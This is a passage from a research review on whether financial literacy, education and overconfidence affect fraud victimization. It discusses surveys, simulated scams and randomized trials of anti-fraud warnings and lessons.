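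In the opportunity-based scams, people with higher literacy were less likely to lose money, although they were not noticeably less likely to respond. This fits the idea that financial knowledge helps people judge an offer once they are considering it. But only 23 of the reports concerned bogus investments, so the result is little guide to the frauds in which the 2006 team found knowledgeable victims. For threat-based scams, DeLiema and colleagues contradict themselves. In one paragraph they list high literacy among the factors associated with a lower risk of loss, and in another they write that literacy did not protect people. They support the second claim with the reasonable argument that understanding inflation is not much help when a caller threatens arrest.

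*The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)* tries to measure both targeting and losses, using a survey that the Bank of Spain and the Spanish securities regulator ran in 2016 and 2017. It analyses 6,207 adults who answered four questions on inflation, compound interest, diversification and risk. In the previous two years, 7.71% had received a fraudulent email asking about their finances, and 2.28% had discovered that someone had used their account or card number without permission. People who answered more questions correctly were more likely to have received such an email, by roughly 1.5 percentage points per correct answer, but were no more or less likely to have had their account or card number used without permission.

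These results appear to match the invented town at the exposure stage and to show no protection at the loss stage, but both measures have serious problems. An unauthorized payment is not a loss through persuasion, because a thief can copy a card number without ever speaking to its owner. Knowing about risk and return could hardly prevent that. The figure for emails is also suspiciously low. In the FINRA Foundation's American survey, 67% remembered an email from abroad offering a large sum in return for a deposit or fee. The questions and time spans were different, but many more than 7.71% of Spaniards had probably received phishing emails, including people who did not recognize or remember them. The Spanish researchers suggest that people who know little about finance may be worse at identifying such messages. If so, the survey question measures whether people notice phishing emails as much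 as whether they receive them.

Of the earlier studies of loss that the Spanish researchers reviewed, two found that knowledgeable people were less likely to be victims, two found that they were more likely, and three found no clear link. Fan and Yu's (2022) analysis of a 2015 Chinese household survey is the hardest of these to reconcile with the idea that knowledge protects people. Among 37,261 adults, those who knew more about finance were more likely to have come across a fraud. Among the 20,433 who had come across one, the more knowledgeable were also more likely to have lost money, so having met at least one fraud can't explain the difference. Knowledgeable people may still have met more frauds each, or have learned about finance as a result of their loss, but the finding is at least consistent with the claim that knowledge raises the risk.

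The newest evidence gives more support to the idea that financial knowledge protects people. *AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* (2026) uses the 2024 National Financial Capability Study, a large survey of US adults, and finds that people who scored higher on tested financial knowledge had lower odds of having lost money to fraud. If they also received more fraudulent offers, as in the town, their lower rate of loss understates how well they resisted. But the result covers fraud in general, not investment fraud specifically, and people who know little about finance may receive more of the other kinds.

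### Education and money

Education is a poor substitute for financial literacy. A history degree doesn't teach people about bonds, and graduates tend to have higher incomes, which attract more people selling investments. In the FINRA Foundation's 2013 report, more educated respondents were more likely to have received one of the 11 offers and to have lost money. The last column below divides the share who lost money by the share who received an offer.

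| Education | Received an offer | Lost money | Lost money, of those with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 76% | 7% | 9% |
| Some college | 86% | 12% | 14% |
| College degree | 90% | 14% | 16% |
| Postgraduate | 91% | 17% | 19% |

The example of the town does not hold here, because exposure rises only slightly with education while the rate of loss among those exposed doubles. One reason may be that the middle column counts someone with a single offer the same as someone with 20. If every offer carried the same risk, people with postgraduate degrees would need to have received a little more than twice as many offers as people who stopped at high school to explain the difference. That is possible, but the survey did not count offers. The most educated were also more willing to take investment risks, rating their willingness at 5.13 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.72 for the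 high-school group. And they had more money to put into penny stocks and oil wells, some of which would have failed with no fraud involved.

Other surveys show a weaker link or none. DeLiema and colleagues found no systematic relationship between schooling and investment fraud among Americans over 50. In the Better Business Bureau survey, education made little or no difference overall, but people who had been to college were less likely than others to respond to phishing and more likely to lose money in opportunity-based scams. Higher financial literacy was associated with fewer losses in those scams, so using degrees as a stand-in for financial knowledge would have given the opposite result. In the Spanish data, the most educated group was the most likely to have suffered an unauthorized payment, though the evidence was weak. Owning more financial products was a clearer risk factor, since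 it gives thieves more to use.

People with more money are not always more likely to lose some of it to fraud. In *How Do Consumers' Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?* (2025), Aditi Routh and Ying Lei Toh, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used a national Federal Reserve survey in which 21% of consumers had experienced financial fraud in 2023. They counted people as financially vulnerable if they could not cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, and as resilient if they could and also had three months' expenses saved. Excluding credit card fraud, 11% of vulnerable consumers had been victims, compared with 7% of resilient ones. Among vulnerable consumers, 4.6% had losses they never fully recovered, compared with 1.6% of resilient consumers.

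This differs from the FINRA Foundation's 2013 survey, in which 8% of households with incomes below $25,000 had lost money, against 14% of those with $100,000 or more. That survey asked mainly about investment offers at any time in a person's life, whereas the Federal Reserve asked about fraud on bank accounts and other financial products in a single year. Poorer people have less reason to attend a seminar on annuities, but a fake message from their bank can reach them as easily as anyone. Routh and Toh suggest that money worries may also make people less attentive to the signs of a scam.

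Their survey did not measure financial literacy, so it cannot show whether knowledge would have helped, and they caution that they cannot identify the causes from the data. Fraud may create some of the vulnerability. A person with $600 in the bank who loses $500 can no longer cover a $400 emergency. If every vulnerable consumer with an unrecovered loss had become vulnerable this way, the victimization rate among the rest of the group would be 6.7%, about the same as for resilient consumers. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the gap between the two groups could depend on whether the fraud came before the vulnerability.

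### Overconfidence

Surveys usually measure overconfidence by comparing people's ratings of their own financial knowledge with their quiz scores. DeLiema and colleagues put both measures on the same scale and classed anyone whose self-rating exceeded their quiz score as overconfident. These people were no more likely than others to have suffered any of the frauds in the 2016 questions. The Spanish researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each measure was above or below average, and about a quarter had an above-average self-rating and a below-average quiz score. This group had no higher rate of unauthorized payments either, although, as with literacy, it is hard to see why confidence would matter to someone whose card number had been stolen.

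In the published Spanish estimates, people who both rated themselves highly and scored well reported the most phishing emails, and overconfident people reported significantly fewer than that group. This again looks more like a difference in noticing the emails than in how often fraudsters sent them. The write-up's summary and conclusion are misleading because they state that overconfident people received more.

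Some other surveys do find a link. *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)* lists three, from China, Italy and the United States. In the Chinese study, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked at which of 3,617 city dwellers had invested because an advertisement, relative or friend promised a return of 50% a year. People who rated their own knowledge highly were more likely to have done so, while tested knowledge made no clear difference. In the Italian study of 2,036 people, Cucinelli and Soana (2023) found that wrong answers on the quiz were associated with more fraud, but "don't know" answers were not. This distinction seems important because someone who knows that they do not understand a bond may ask for help or leave it alone, while someone with a mistaken belief about it has no reason to do either. However, DeLiema and colleagues looked separately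 at people who answered "don't know" in the American data and found no difference in their risk.

An overconfidence score calculated by subtracting tested knowledge from self-rated knowledge also makes it hard to tell which of the two matters. People can get a high score by rating their knowledge highly or by doing badly on the quiz, so a link with fraud may only mean that people who know less lose more. The Chinese result avoids this problem because it considers self-rated and tested knowledge separately. The Better Business Bureau survey partly avoids it too. In that survey, DeLiema and colleagues found that people who thought they were good at everyday money matters, such as managing accounts and tracking spending, were more likely to lose money in threat-based scams. But people can feel competent at managing a current account without overestimating their knowledge of investment.

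*AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* found that overconfidence was linked to a higher chance of having lost money to fraud among people willing to use AI for financial advice, but made no clear difference among those who were not. Confident people who accept advice from software may check less, but the survey measured willingness rather than use and did not show that any AI advice led to a loss. People who like new financial technology may also do more of their business online, where many frauds begin. The link appeared in only one part of the sample, so it needs repeating in another survey before anyone relies on it.

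The survey evidence that overconfidence leads to fraud losses is suggestive but inconsistent, and much weaker than the popularity of this explanation implies. Surveys may understate the effect because they measure victims' confidence after the fraud, when losing money may already have lowered it.

### What a single interview cannot settle

All of these surveys are *cross-sectional*, meaning that they measure everything about a person at one time. Like the 2006 survey, they therefore have the weakness that some victims may have learned about finance after the fraud.

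Learning after a loss can even reverse the apparent effect of financial literacy. In the invented town, 15 of the less literate people became victims. If ten of them then read enough about finance to pass the quiz, a later survey would count them as literate. The literate group would then have 40 victims among the 610 people who had heard the pitch, or 6.6%, and the less literate group would have 5 among 90, or 5.6%. Knowledge would appear to make people slightly more likely to fall for the pitch, when it had actually cut their risk by two-thirds.

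Attitudes could change in the same way. In the 2023 online survey, DeLiema and colleagues found that 25% of the people with the strongest belief that the world is unfair had lost money to a scam, against 17% of those with the weakest. This belief might make people easier to defraud, but the team acknowledges that being defrauded could also have changed respondents' views.

A second problem is that people can report only the frauds they notice, and knowledgeable people are probably better at noticing. The wider awareness of fraud types that ThinkAdvisor reported among people with higher financial literacy would also help them recognize their own losses and mention them in a survey. Among the over-50s DeLiema and colleagues studied, those who rated their financial knowledge highly were more likely to say that someone had used, or tried to use, one of their accounts without permission. The team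 thought these people might be better at spotting it.

Suppose that four in five literate victims in the town realize they were defrauded, but only one in three less literate victims do. A survey would then find 24 literate victims out of 600 who heard the pitch (4%) and 5 less literate victims out of 100 (5%), so the true threefold difference would almost vanish. A survey covering only losses would make literate people look nearly five times as likely as less literate people to be victims, when they are really twice as likely. Pride might have the opposite effect if people who see themselves as experts are the least willing to admit being fooled. No survey has measured how far the two tendencies cancel out.

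Fan and Yu treated encounters with fraud in the 2015 Chinese household survey as exposure, while Wei and colleagues (2021) used the same survey but treated financially literate people's reports of fraud as evidence that they were better at detecting it. Someone who reports a fraud may have been unlucky enough to attract one or perceptive enough to recognise it, and their survey answer would be the same in either case.

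Repeated surveys could fix some of these problems. The Health and Retirement Study returns to the same people, so researchers could give them the quiz in one round and ask about losses in later ones. This would rule out the possibility that victims learned from the fraud before taking the quiz. DeLiema and colleagues planned to use later rounds to track victims' wealth. Repeated surveys would still miss victims who never realize they were defrauded. To find them, researchers need bank or police records, or an offer they make themselves so they can see who accepts it.

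## Simulated scams and mock offers

In a simulated scam, researchers make the false offer themselves. This avoids the two main faults of surveys, because every participant gets the same approach and the researchers observe who complies. If participants take a finance quiz beforehand, they can't have learned the answers from the scam.

Even in these studies, people who know more about finance may also be younger, healthier or richer, and any of these might affect whether they comply. Researchers also cannot take participants' savings, so they stop the simulated scam early and record a step towards a loss, such as giving a stranger part of an identity number. In the Better Business Bureau survey, more than half of the people who engaged with a scammer lost nothing, so someone who fails a simulated scam might not have lost money in a real one.

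### A false agency calls 644 older people

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, imitated a common impersonation scam. Their participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area, which assesses its members clinically every year and had already tested their financial literacy. In the autumn of 2021 the team wrote to 644 of them in the name of a fictitious "US Retirement Protection Task Force". The letter warned of a possible breach of the recipient's account and asked them to confirm their details by telephone or on a website. A live agent also tried twice to ring each person to say that there had been suspicious activity on a file linked to their state pension and health insurance, and to ask whether they had authorized it.

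The team classed people as complying if they spoke to the agent without suspicion, confirmed that they had not made the change, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

| | Did not engage | Engaged with suspicion | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Financial literacy score (out of 100) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Scam awareness (1 to 7, lower is more aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
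| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Have dementia | 14% | 4% | 14% |

Of the 644 people in the sample, 106 (16.4%) complied, and nearly three quarters of those 106 gave personal information. About 30 people, close to 5% of the sample, gave the four digits. But most of the sample never spoke to the agent. Of the 186 who answered the telephone, 94 complied, or about half. Another 17 rang the number in the letter or email themselves, and 12 of them complied.

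Which figure better measures susceptibility depends on why the others did not pick up. Some may have been out, and since the call never reached them, they should be excluded, which gives the rate of one half. Others may ignore every unknown number, which protects them very well against this scam, and excluding them would make older people look easier to fool than they are. The team could not tell these cases apart. It also recorded 246 visits to the website but could identify only 20 of the visitors, so some people in the first column may have gone further than the table suggests.

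Financial literacy seems to have made no difference to whether people spoke to the agent. The 203 who did averaged about 76 on the test, and the 441 who did not averaged about 75. Among those who spoke to the agent, people who complied scored 7.2 points lower than people who were suspicious (confidence interval 1.2 to 13.3 points). A survey of victims and non-victims would in effect have compared the people who complied with everyone else in the sample, and found a gap of only about 3 points.

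Scam awareness differed more clearly across the three groups (p < .001) than financial literacy did (p = .01). People who complied were less aware of scams than both those who talked to the caller but were suspicious and those who never engaged. Part of the benefit of awareness therefore seems to come from not talking to the caller at all. Among people who did talk, the suspicious and the compliant differed about as much in literacy as in awareness, relative to the spread of scores on each measure.

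The people who complied had slightly more education than the others, but the difference was not significant (p = .27), and neither were the differences in income, loneliness or trust. With 20 characteristics compared, one would be expected to reach p = .05 by chance. The result for awareness is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the result for literacy is less secure.

The literacy result also depends partly on dementia, which affected 15 of the people who complied and 4 of the suspicious group. When Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, the suspicious group still had the highest average literacy score, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. Scam awareness was still lowest among those who complied. Excluding 19 of the 203 people who spoke to the agent would not reduce statistical power much, so the gap in literacy probably shrank. Some of the apparent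 protection from financial knowledge presumably came from not having dementia.

The participants' average age was 85.6, which limits what the experiment can show about other people. At that age, a low score on a finance test may mean that someone never learned the subject or has begun to forget it, and forgetting would also make it harder to keep track of a caller's story. A 50-year-old with a low score is much more likely to have never learned the subject. The sample was also 78% women and 92% white, with an average of 16 years of education.

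The team thought its figures were probably too low, because its agent put no pressure on people and claimed to represent an invented agency, whereas a fraudster would have named a real one. That seems right for the calls themselves. But the definition of compliance was broad enough to include someone who truthfully said "no, I didn't change anything" and hung up, having lost nothing. The participants had also spent years giving personal details to researchers, which may have made them more cooperative than most people.

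### Prize letters

The Exeter psychologists had run a similar test by post for the Office of Fair Trading. They sent 10,000 imitation prize-draw letters, half to members of the general public and half to people on a list of postal lottery players. Half of the envelopes opened with a letter from the university explaining the research, and the other half opened with the prize offer, so recipients found the explanation only if they read on. The team called replies to the first version "cold" and replies to the second "hot". It also varied the size of the prize, how official the letter looked and whether the wording played on excitement.

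Nobody could claim the prize. Recipients could return a questionnaire about how they had felt on first reading the letter, and 422 (8.4%) did so in the cold version and 525 (10.5%) in the hot one. These rates measure willingness to answer questions, so they are weak evidence of how many people would have been caught. Still, an apparent scam drew more replies than a polite request for help with research.

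People who had responded to a scam before rated their inclination to respond at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the rest rated theirs at about 1. This was by far the largest difference in the experiment. The questionnaire asked only for sex and age, so the mailing provides no evidence on whether education or knowledge of lotteries protects people.

Two American experiments did collect information on education. For *Call to Claim your Prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues wrote a letter modelled on 25 real scam letters from a postal inspector in Los Angeles. It told readers to ring an "activation number" to claim their winnings. The team showed it to people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked how likely they were to ring, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

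In the first experiment, with 211 people, 49% said that they were at least somewhat likely to ring. The team had expected between 5% and 10%. Naming well-known shops as the source of the reader's details or setting a deadline made no reliable difference overall, although fraudsters constantly use both. When asked about the risks, 61% wrote that the letter might be a scam. Since the two percentages add up to 110%, at least one person in ten must have suspected a scam and been willing to ring anyway. Similarly, a man in the Exeter interviews paid £12 for a prize that he didn't believe in.

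The second experiment gave each of 291 people one of three letters, which asked for no fee, $5 or $100. Overall, 26% were at least somewhat likely to ring. The average rating was 3.19 with no fee, 2.48 with a $5 fee and 2.39 with a $100 fee. If people had been weighing the cost, the $100 fee should have put off many more of them than the $5 fee. It seems more likely that any fee acted as a warning sign, which would be useful because every lottery scam demands money up front.

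In both experiments, people with more education were less willing to ring, but education explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the answers. People's ratings of their own skill with numbers made no difference, and Wood and colleagues did not test anyone's financial knowledge. The perceived size of the benefits explained more than 40% of the variation, but this may not mean much, since someone who has decided to ring will naturally say that it is worth doing.

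The lottery victims in the 2006 study had less schooling than the public, but perhaps only because prize letters went mainly to people with less schooling. In the experiments by Wood and colleagues, everyone read the same letter, and people with less education were still a little more interested. They suggest that education protects against prize scams but not investment scams, which would be consistent with the opposite profiles of the two kinds of victim. Their experiments tested only the claim about prize scams.

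### A guaranteed 25% a year

In a 2024 survey published in October 2025, the FINRA Foundation tested a mock investment offer on 2,861 Americans with investments outside their retirement accounts. The offer promised "a guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return every year for the next 5 years", which would turn $1,000 into about $3,050. No genuine investment can promise this, and both the guarantee and the size of the return are classic signs of fraud. Half of the investors said they would invest.

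Investors with high investing knowledge were less likely to say yes (36%) than those with low knowledge (49%). Both figures are below the 50% for the whole sample, so the remaining investors, presumably those with middling knowledge, must have said yes more often than either group. This hints that a little knowledge can be worse than none, but it may only mean that people who knew very little chose "don't know" more often. The full report, *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025), gives all three answers for other groups.

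| | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investors | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Investing for under 2 years | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| 2 to under 10 years | 61% | 16% | 22% |
| 10 years or more | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| High school or less | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Some college | 51% | 18% | 30% |
| College degree | 45% | 22% | 33% |

Experienced and educated investors accepted the offer less often, almost entirely because more of them were unsure. About a fifth of almost every group rejected it outright. Lin and colleagues suggest that unsure investors may be at least somewhat cautious. That is plausible, since a person who hesitates may look the company up. But a fraudster on the telephone would try to exploit that hesitation, and the survey doesn't show how many of the unsure would end up refusing.

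Of the investors who rated their own knowledge highly, 51% would have taken the offer, almost the same share as among investors in general, even though the confident investors got more quiz questions right. Lin and colleagues treat this as a sign that overconfidence puts investors at risk, but a fairer reading is that confidence made little difference.

A second survey complicates the result for experience. In *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) asked almost the same question of 1,004 adults, including people with no investments, and 63% said they would definitely or probably invest. Investors were more likely to say so than non-investors (72% against 52%), as were people earning over $100,000 compared with those earning under $50,000 (74% against 58%). Some of this may have little to do with spotting fraud, since people with no money to spare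 have a good reason to turn down any investment.

InvestmentNews' *Advisors face an awareness gap* reports that, in the FINRA Foundation survey covered by ThinkAdvisor, people with higher financial literacy were better at naming most types of fraud, but not schemes that promise quick money or prizes.

### Saying yes and paying

Except for the Chicago calls, all of these studies measured what people said they would do, or how they remembered feeling. Such answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, because someone who ticks "yes" in a survey might still check the seller's registration, or ask a relative, before sending $10,000. The FINRA question is particularly prone to this problem, because some respondents may have taken the guarantee as true, and investing would be sensible if a 25% return really were guaranteed.

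Small changes in the answer options also seem to matter. Investors in the 2024 survey could answer yes, no or don't know, and 50% said yes. Fontes and colleagues also offered "definitely" and "probably", and 72% of their investors chose definitely yes or probably yes. The samples differed too, so the answer options may not explain the whole gap, but neither percentage is a good estimate of how many investors would hand over money.

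People may also misjudge what would sway them. In the Exeter mailing, the cold group said they would be more interested in a large prize than a small one. The hot group had briefly faced what looked like a real offer, and the size of the prize made no clear difference to them.

Mock offers can also understate people's vulnerability. Surveys lack the pressure of a scammer who calls repeatedly and takes an interest in the person's life, so people who confidently say no may overrate their ability to resist. This is the more serious problem when judging whether knowledge protects people, because education teaches them the correct answer. A well-informed person may give that answer in a survey and still pay a caller who has gained their trust. Mock offers would then overstate how much knowledge protects people. This problem affects the Chicago experiment less, because its participants thought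 the call was real.

### How much literacy helps when everyone gets the same offer

The Chicago results give a rough estimate of the difference literacy makes. If scores followed a bell curve in both groups who spoke to the agent, a person scoring 85 would have had about a 46% chance of complying, compared with about 58% for a person scoring 67. The higher scorer's risk is about a fifth lower. The gap between the two scores is roughly the normal spread in the sample, so the comparison is between someone fairly knowledgeable and someone fairly uninformed. The estimate includes people with dementia, and the difference would probably be smaller without them.

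In the FINRA mock offer, high knowledge reduced the share of investors who said yes by about a quarter, from 49% to 36%. The agreement between the two estimates should not count for much, since one comes from 85-year-olds on the telephone and the other from investors ticking a box. Still, both suggest that financial literacy gives modest protection and that a large share of knowledgeable people remain willing to go along.

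These figures are evidence against the claim that knowledge raises the risk of fraud, at least for people with the highest scores. They don't rule out the possibility that knowledge has no effect, because participants already had their knowledge before the study, and good health or long experience could produce the same gaps. To show that knowledge itself helps, researchers have to teach some people and not others before the simulated scam. Some researchers have tested warnings this way, using mock calls.

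None of these studies offered people a bogus investment to see who would try to pay. Investment fraud is the only kind of fraud in which known victims scored higher than other people. The mock offer was the nearest substitute for such a test, but it left out the repeated calls, the flattery and the recommendation from a friend that many of those victims had encountered.

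## Trials of warnings and short lessons

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lot who receives a warning. The two groups should then start with the same average knowledge, health and savings, so any later difference in how they respond to a fraudulent offer comes from the warning or from chance. The main trials on fraud tested telephone warnings, letters and lessons lasting a few minutes. These trials tested forewarning and persuasion knowledge. None taught ordinary finance, so we can't tell from them whether a course on bonds and mutual funds would protect anyone.

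### Warnings by telephone

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes one of the earliest trials, which AARP ran in 2003. Volunteers phoned and reached 119 people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call sheets. They warned a randomly chosen group about telemarketing fraud and asked the rest about television shows. Within five days, another caller gave everyone a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less likely to go along with it.

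The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee of researchers, companies and US agencies, describes two more results from the AARP work. People who had worked out their own plan for ending a telemarketing call responded less to a later pitch. Telling people to picture someone in a black ski mask at the door asking for money did not help.

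In a larger study, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested whether a warning still works after more than five days and whether it protects against a scam it did not describe. The US Postal Inspection Service had identified all 895 participants as fraud victims. AARP volunteers rang them and either warned them about the scam they would later meet, warned them about a different scam, or asked about their taste in television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had once worked as a telemarketer rang with a mock offer. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the caller said that the person qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that the company would help them apply for a fee of $279. Anyone who agreed would receive an information package and an invoice. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020) point out in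 *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* that the participants had not consented beforehand, so they had no particular reason to suspect a test.

The team sorted the answers into clear acceptance, sceptical acceptance, hesitant refusal and clear refusal. Both warnings made clear acceptance less common than in the group asked about television. People warned about the same scam were also more likely to refuse clearly, while those warned about a different scam were more likely to accept the package but express doubts.

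Accepting with doubts is only a partial success, because the person would still receive an invoice and a real fraudster would have the name of someone willing to talk. But many people who engage with a scammer pull out before paying, so doubts at this stage may well prevent losses later. The mock scam stopped too early to show how many of the doubters would have paid.

The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked after four. This is odd, because one would expect an accurate description to help for longer. People may forget the details of a story, such as a grant and a service fee, sooner than they lose a general suspicion of callers. The difference could also be due to chance. If the team split the 895 people evenly among three kinds of call and two delays, each group had about 150 people. With groups of that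 size, one warning's effect can be statistically significant and the other's not, even if their true effects are much the same.

### A three-minute lesson on persuasion

Pratkanis's team thought that investment fraud victims lacked persuasion knowledge, and Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of teaching it in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* They ran the trial in May 2019 with 1,976 members of a nationally representative US panel. A third watched a three-minute video about five tactics: promises of huge returns, a show of expertise, claims that many others have already joined, false urgency, and small gifts that create a sense of debt. Another third read the same material as text, and the rest received no lesson.

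Everyone then saw three investment offers in random order and rated how likely they would be to invest, if they had the money, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). The team had adapted two of the offers from real deceptive pitches and copied the third word for word from a large brokerage firm. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson were due to get it again in the other format. Six months after the start, 1,780 people rated the same offers and some new ones.

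| Average interest in investing (1 to 10) | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, straight afterwards | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 | – |
| Legitimate offer, straight afterwards | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 | – |
| Fraudulent offers, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Straight after the lesson, interest in the fraudulent offers was about two fifths lower than in the group that had no lesson. People who had the lesson put the chance of losing money on these offers at about 55% on average, compared with 29% among those who did not. The first column shows that people who had no lesson were slightly keener on the fraudulent offers than on the genuine investment, and thought them less likely to lose money.

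Responses to the genuine offer help show whether the lesson taught people to spot fraud or merely frightened them away from investing. Interest in the genuine offer fell by 12% after the text and 7% after the video. Both falls were statistically significant but far smaller than those for the fraudulent offers, and at six months the team found no measurable effect on legitimate offers in any group. The lesson therefore mostly made people more discerning, though it also made them a little warier of offers in general at first.

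However, the test of discernment was fairly easy. The fraudulent pitches contained several tactics that participants had just learned about, and an ordinary brokerage advertisement probably contains fewer. Honest sellers sometimes use the same tactics, and a patient fraudster might avoid the obvious ones. Participants had also just watched a film about investment fraud, so they could guess why somebody was asking them about investments. The large initial effect therefore probably overstates how well people would judge an offer that arrives unannounced.

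A single lesson had lost its effect by six months. Burke and colleagues did not test people in between, so they can't say whether this took one month or five. After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, people assigned a reminder were still 0.55 points less interested in the fraudulent offers than those who had no lesson. This 9.5% reduction was roughly a quarter of the original effect.

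The reminder group had seen the material twice, and its last lesson was three months old, while everyone else's was six months old. A single lesson might also have kept some of its effect for three months, so the benefit may have come partly from timing. Either way, the advice for someone planning a campaign is to keep repeating the lesson.

The reminder also improved people's knowledge of how to check an investment. Of those without a lesson, 43% answered all five questions on this correctly, and the reminder raised that share by nine percentage points. About half of the reminded group still got at least one question wrong after two lessons.

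Burke and colleagues also compared the effects after six months by participants' scores on a 14-question financial literacy test. Nearly all of the reminder's effect was among the top two thirds of scorers. For the bottom third, the estimated effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results by general cognitive ability followed the same pattern. Worryingly, people in the bottom third for cognitive ability who had only read the text put the chance of losing money on the fraudulent offers about six percentage points lower than similar people who had received no lesson.

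That last result comes from a subgroup and may be due to chance, but there is a possible mechanism. The Advisory Group's review cites an experiment in which older adults who had repeatedly heard that a claim was false later remembered it as true. Someone who received a text warning about guaranteed returns might likewise remember only the promise.

The lesson helped the better informed most, perhaps because they had the background to apply it. This suggests that warnings and financial knowledge are not substitutes, since the lesson would then have helped the least informed most. Sellers of bogus investments are also more likely to approach the better informed. The trial therefore gives some support to the view that the knowledgeable victims in the 2006 survey lacked something that a short lesson can supply, at least for a while.

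### Letters to people who had already paid

*Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that measured actual payments. It drew on mail intercepted by the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates postal fraud. Inspectors stop envelopes on their way to addresses where scammers collect money. If the recipient can't show that the business is honest, inspectors send the envelopes back with a "Return to Sender" sticker and no explanation. The trial randomly divided 2,857 return addresses from these envelopes into three groups.

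Households in the control group got only the usual returned envelope. The second group also received a letter in which the Inspection Service told them that they had paid a scammer, that others might approach them, and how to recognize scam mail. The third group received the same letter with a brochure inviting them to become "Fraud Fighters", followed by four more mailings two weeks apart, including a tabloid newspaper and a thank-you card. For four months from late March 2023, the inspectors watched for new payments from these households. The team excluded addresses where mail was undeliverable, which left 2,253.

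| | Returned envelope only | One letter | Repeated mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 766 | 763 | 724 |
| Paid a scammer again | 219 (28.6%) | 200 (26.2%) | 170 (23.5%) |
| Difference from control (percentage points) | – | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Relative reduction | – | 8.3% | 17.9% |

Other accounts of the trial give larger figures. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reported that one letter cut repeat victimization by 8.6% and repeated mailings cut it by 22.4%. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) gave the second figure as 22%. These are relative reductions, measured as a share of the control group's rate. In absolute terms, about 5 fewer households in every 100 paid again after the repeated mailings, so the Inspection Service would have to send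 the whole series to about 20 households to stop one from paying again.

The 22.4% matches the fall in the number of households that paid again, from 219 to 170, without adjusting for the smaller size of the third group. That group lost more addresses to undeliverable mail (228, against 186 in the control group), probably because each extra mailing gave the post office another chance to return one. The groups were almost equal in size at the start, so the unadjusted comparison would be fair if none of the households with undeliverable mail paid a scammer. But the team left those households out of its count, so 17.9% is the safer figure.

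Chance could easily explain the result for the single letter. If the letter did nothing, a gap of that size or larger would still appear about three times in ten. The evidence for repeated mailings is stronger. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the trial, reports a p-value of .029, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of less than one percentage point to one of nearly ten. The trial also doesn't show that repeated mailings work better than one letter, because the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The team had planned for 10,000 addresses, which would have given much clearer answers, but scam mail had fallen during the pandemic.

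Most of the households had a long history of paying scammers. About three quarters of the addresses also appeared in customer databases that inspectors seized from four scam operations active between 1999 and 2018. Among these long-term victims, the mailings seem to have influenced only the occasional payers.

| Payments in the four months, long-term victims | Returned envelope only | One letter | Repeated mailings |
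|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Two or more | 13.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

The differences in this table could be due to chance, but if real, they affect how much money the letters saved. In the seized databases, the 9% of victims who had paid more than 20 times accounted for 62% of the money the scammers took. If these people ignored the letters, total losses probably fell by a smaller percentage than the number of victims did.

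The volume of scam mail these people receive may be part of the reason. Suppose a warning cuts the chance of paying from 10% to 8% for each letter. Over five scam letters, the chance of paying at least once falls from 41% to 34%. Over 20 letters, it falls from 88% to 81%, so most people would still pay at least once. Because scammers keep sucker lists, the households that most needed the warning were also likely to get the most scam mail.

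The inspectors could count only the payments they intercepted, so the true rates of repeat payment were higher in all three groups. They could not see whether a household had switched to paying by telephone. The trial also does not show how long the benefit lasts, because monitoring ended about two and a half months after the third group's last mailing in early May. The inspectors had meant to continue for longer, but the contractor who watched outgoing mail at Kennedy Airport left and they could not fill the post.

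### Remembering the warning in time

Psychologists had studied forewarning in the laboratory for decades before anyone tried it on fraud victims. In 2003, Wendy Wood (not the Wood who ran the prize-letter experiments) and Jeffrey Quinn pooled the results of this research in two meta-analyses. Daiku and colleagues cite these meta-analyses as showing that a warning is enough to make people resist persuasion, and that its effect depends on how much the topic matters to the person.

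Warnings are usually thought to work because people use the time before the message to think of arguments against it. In one experiment, distracting people during that time removed the benefit of the warning. But most participants in such experiments knew that a persuasive message was coming. Someone who reads a police leaflet doesn't know that a scammer will ring months later, and so doesn't prepare. When the call comes, they have to remember the leaflet, connect it with the caller and think of an objection while the caller is still talking.

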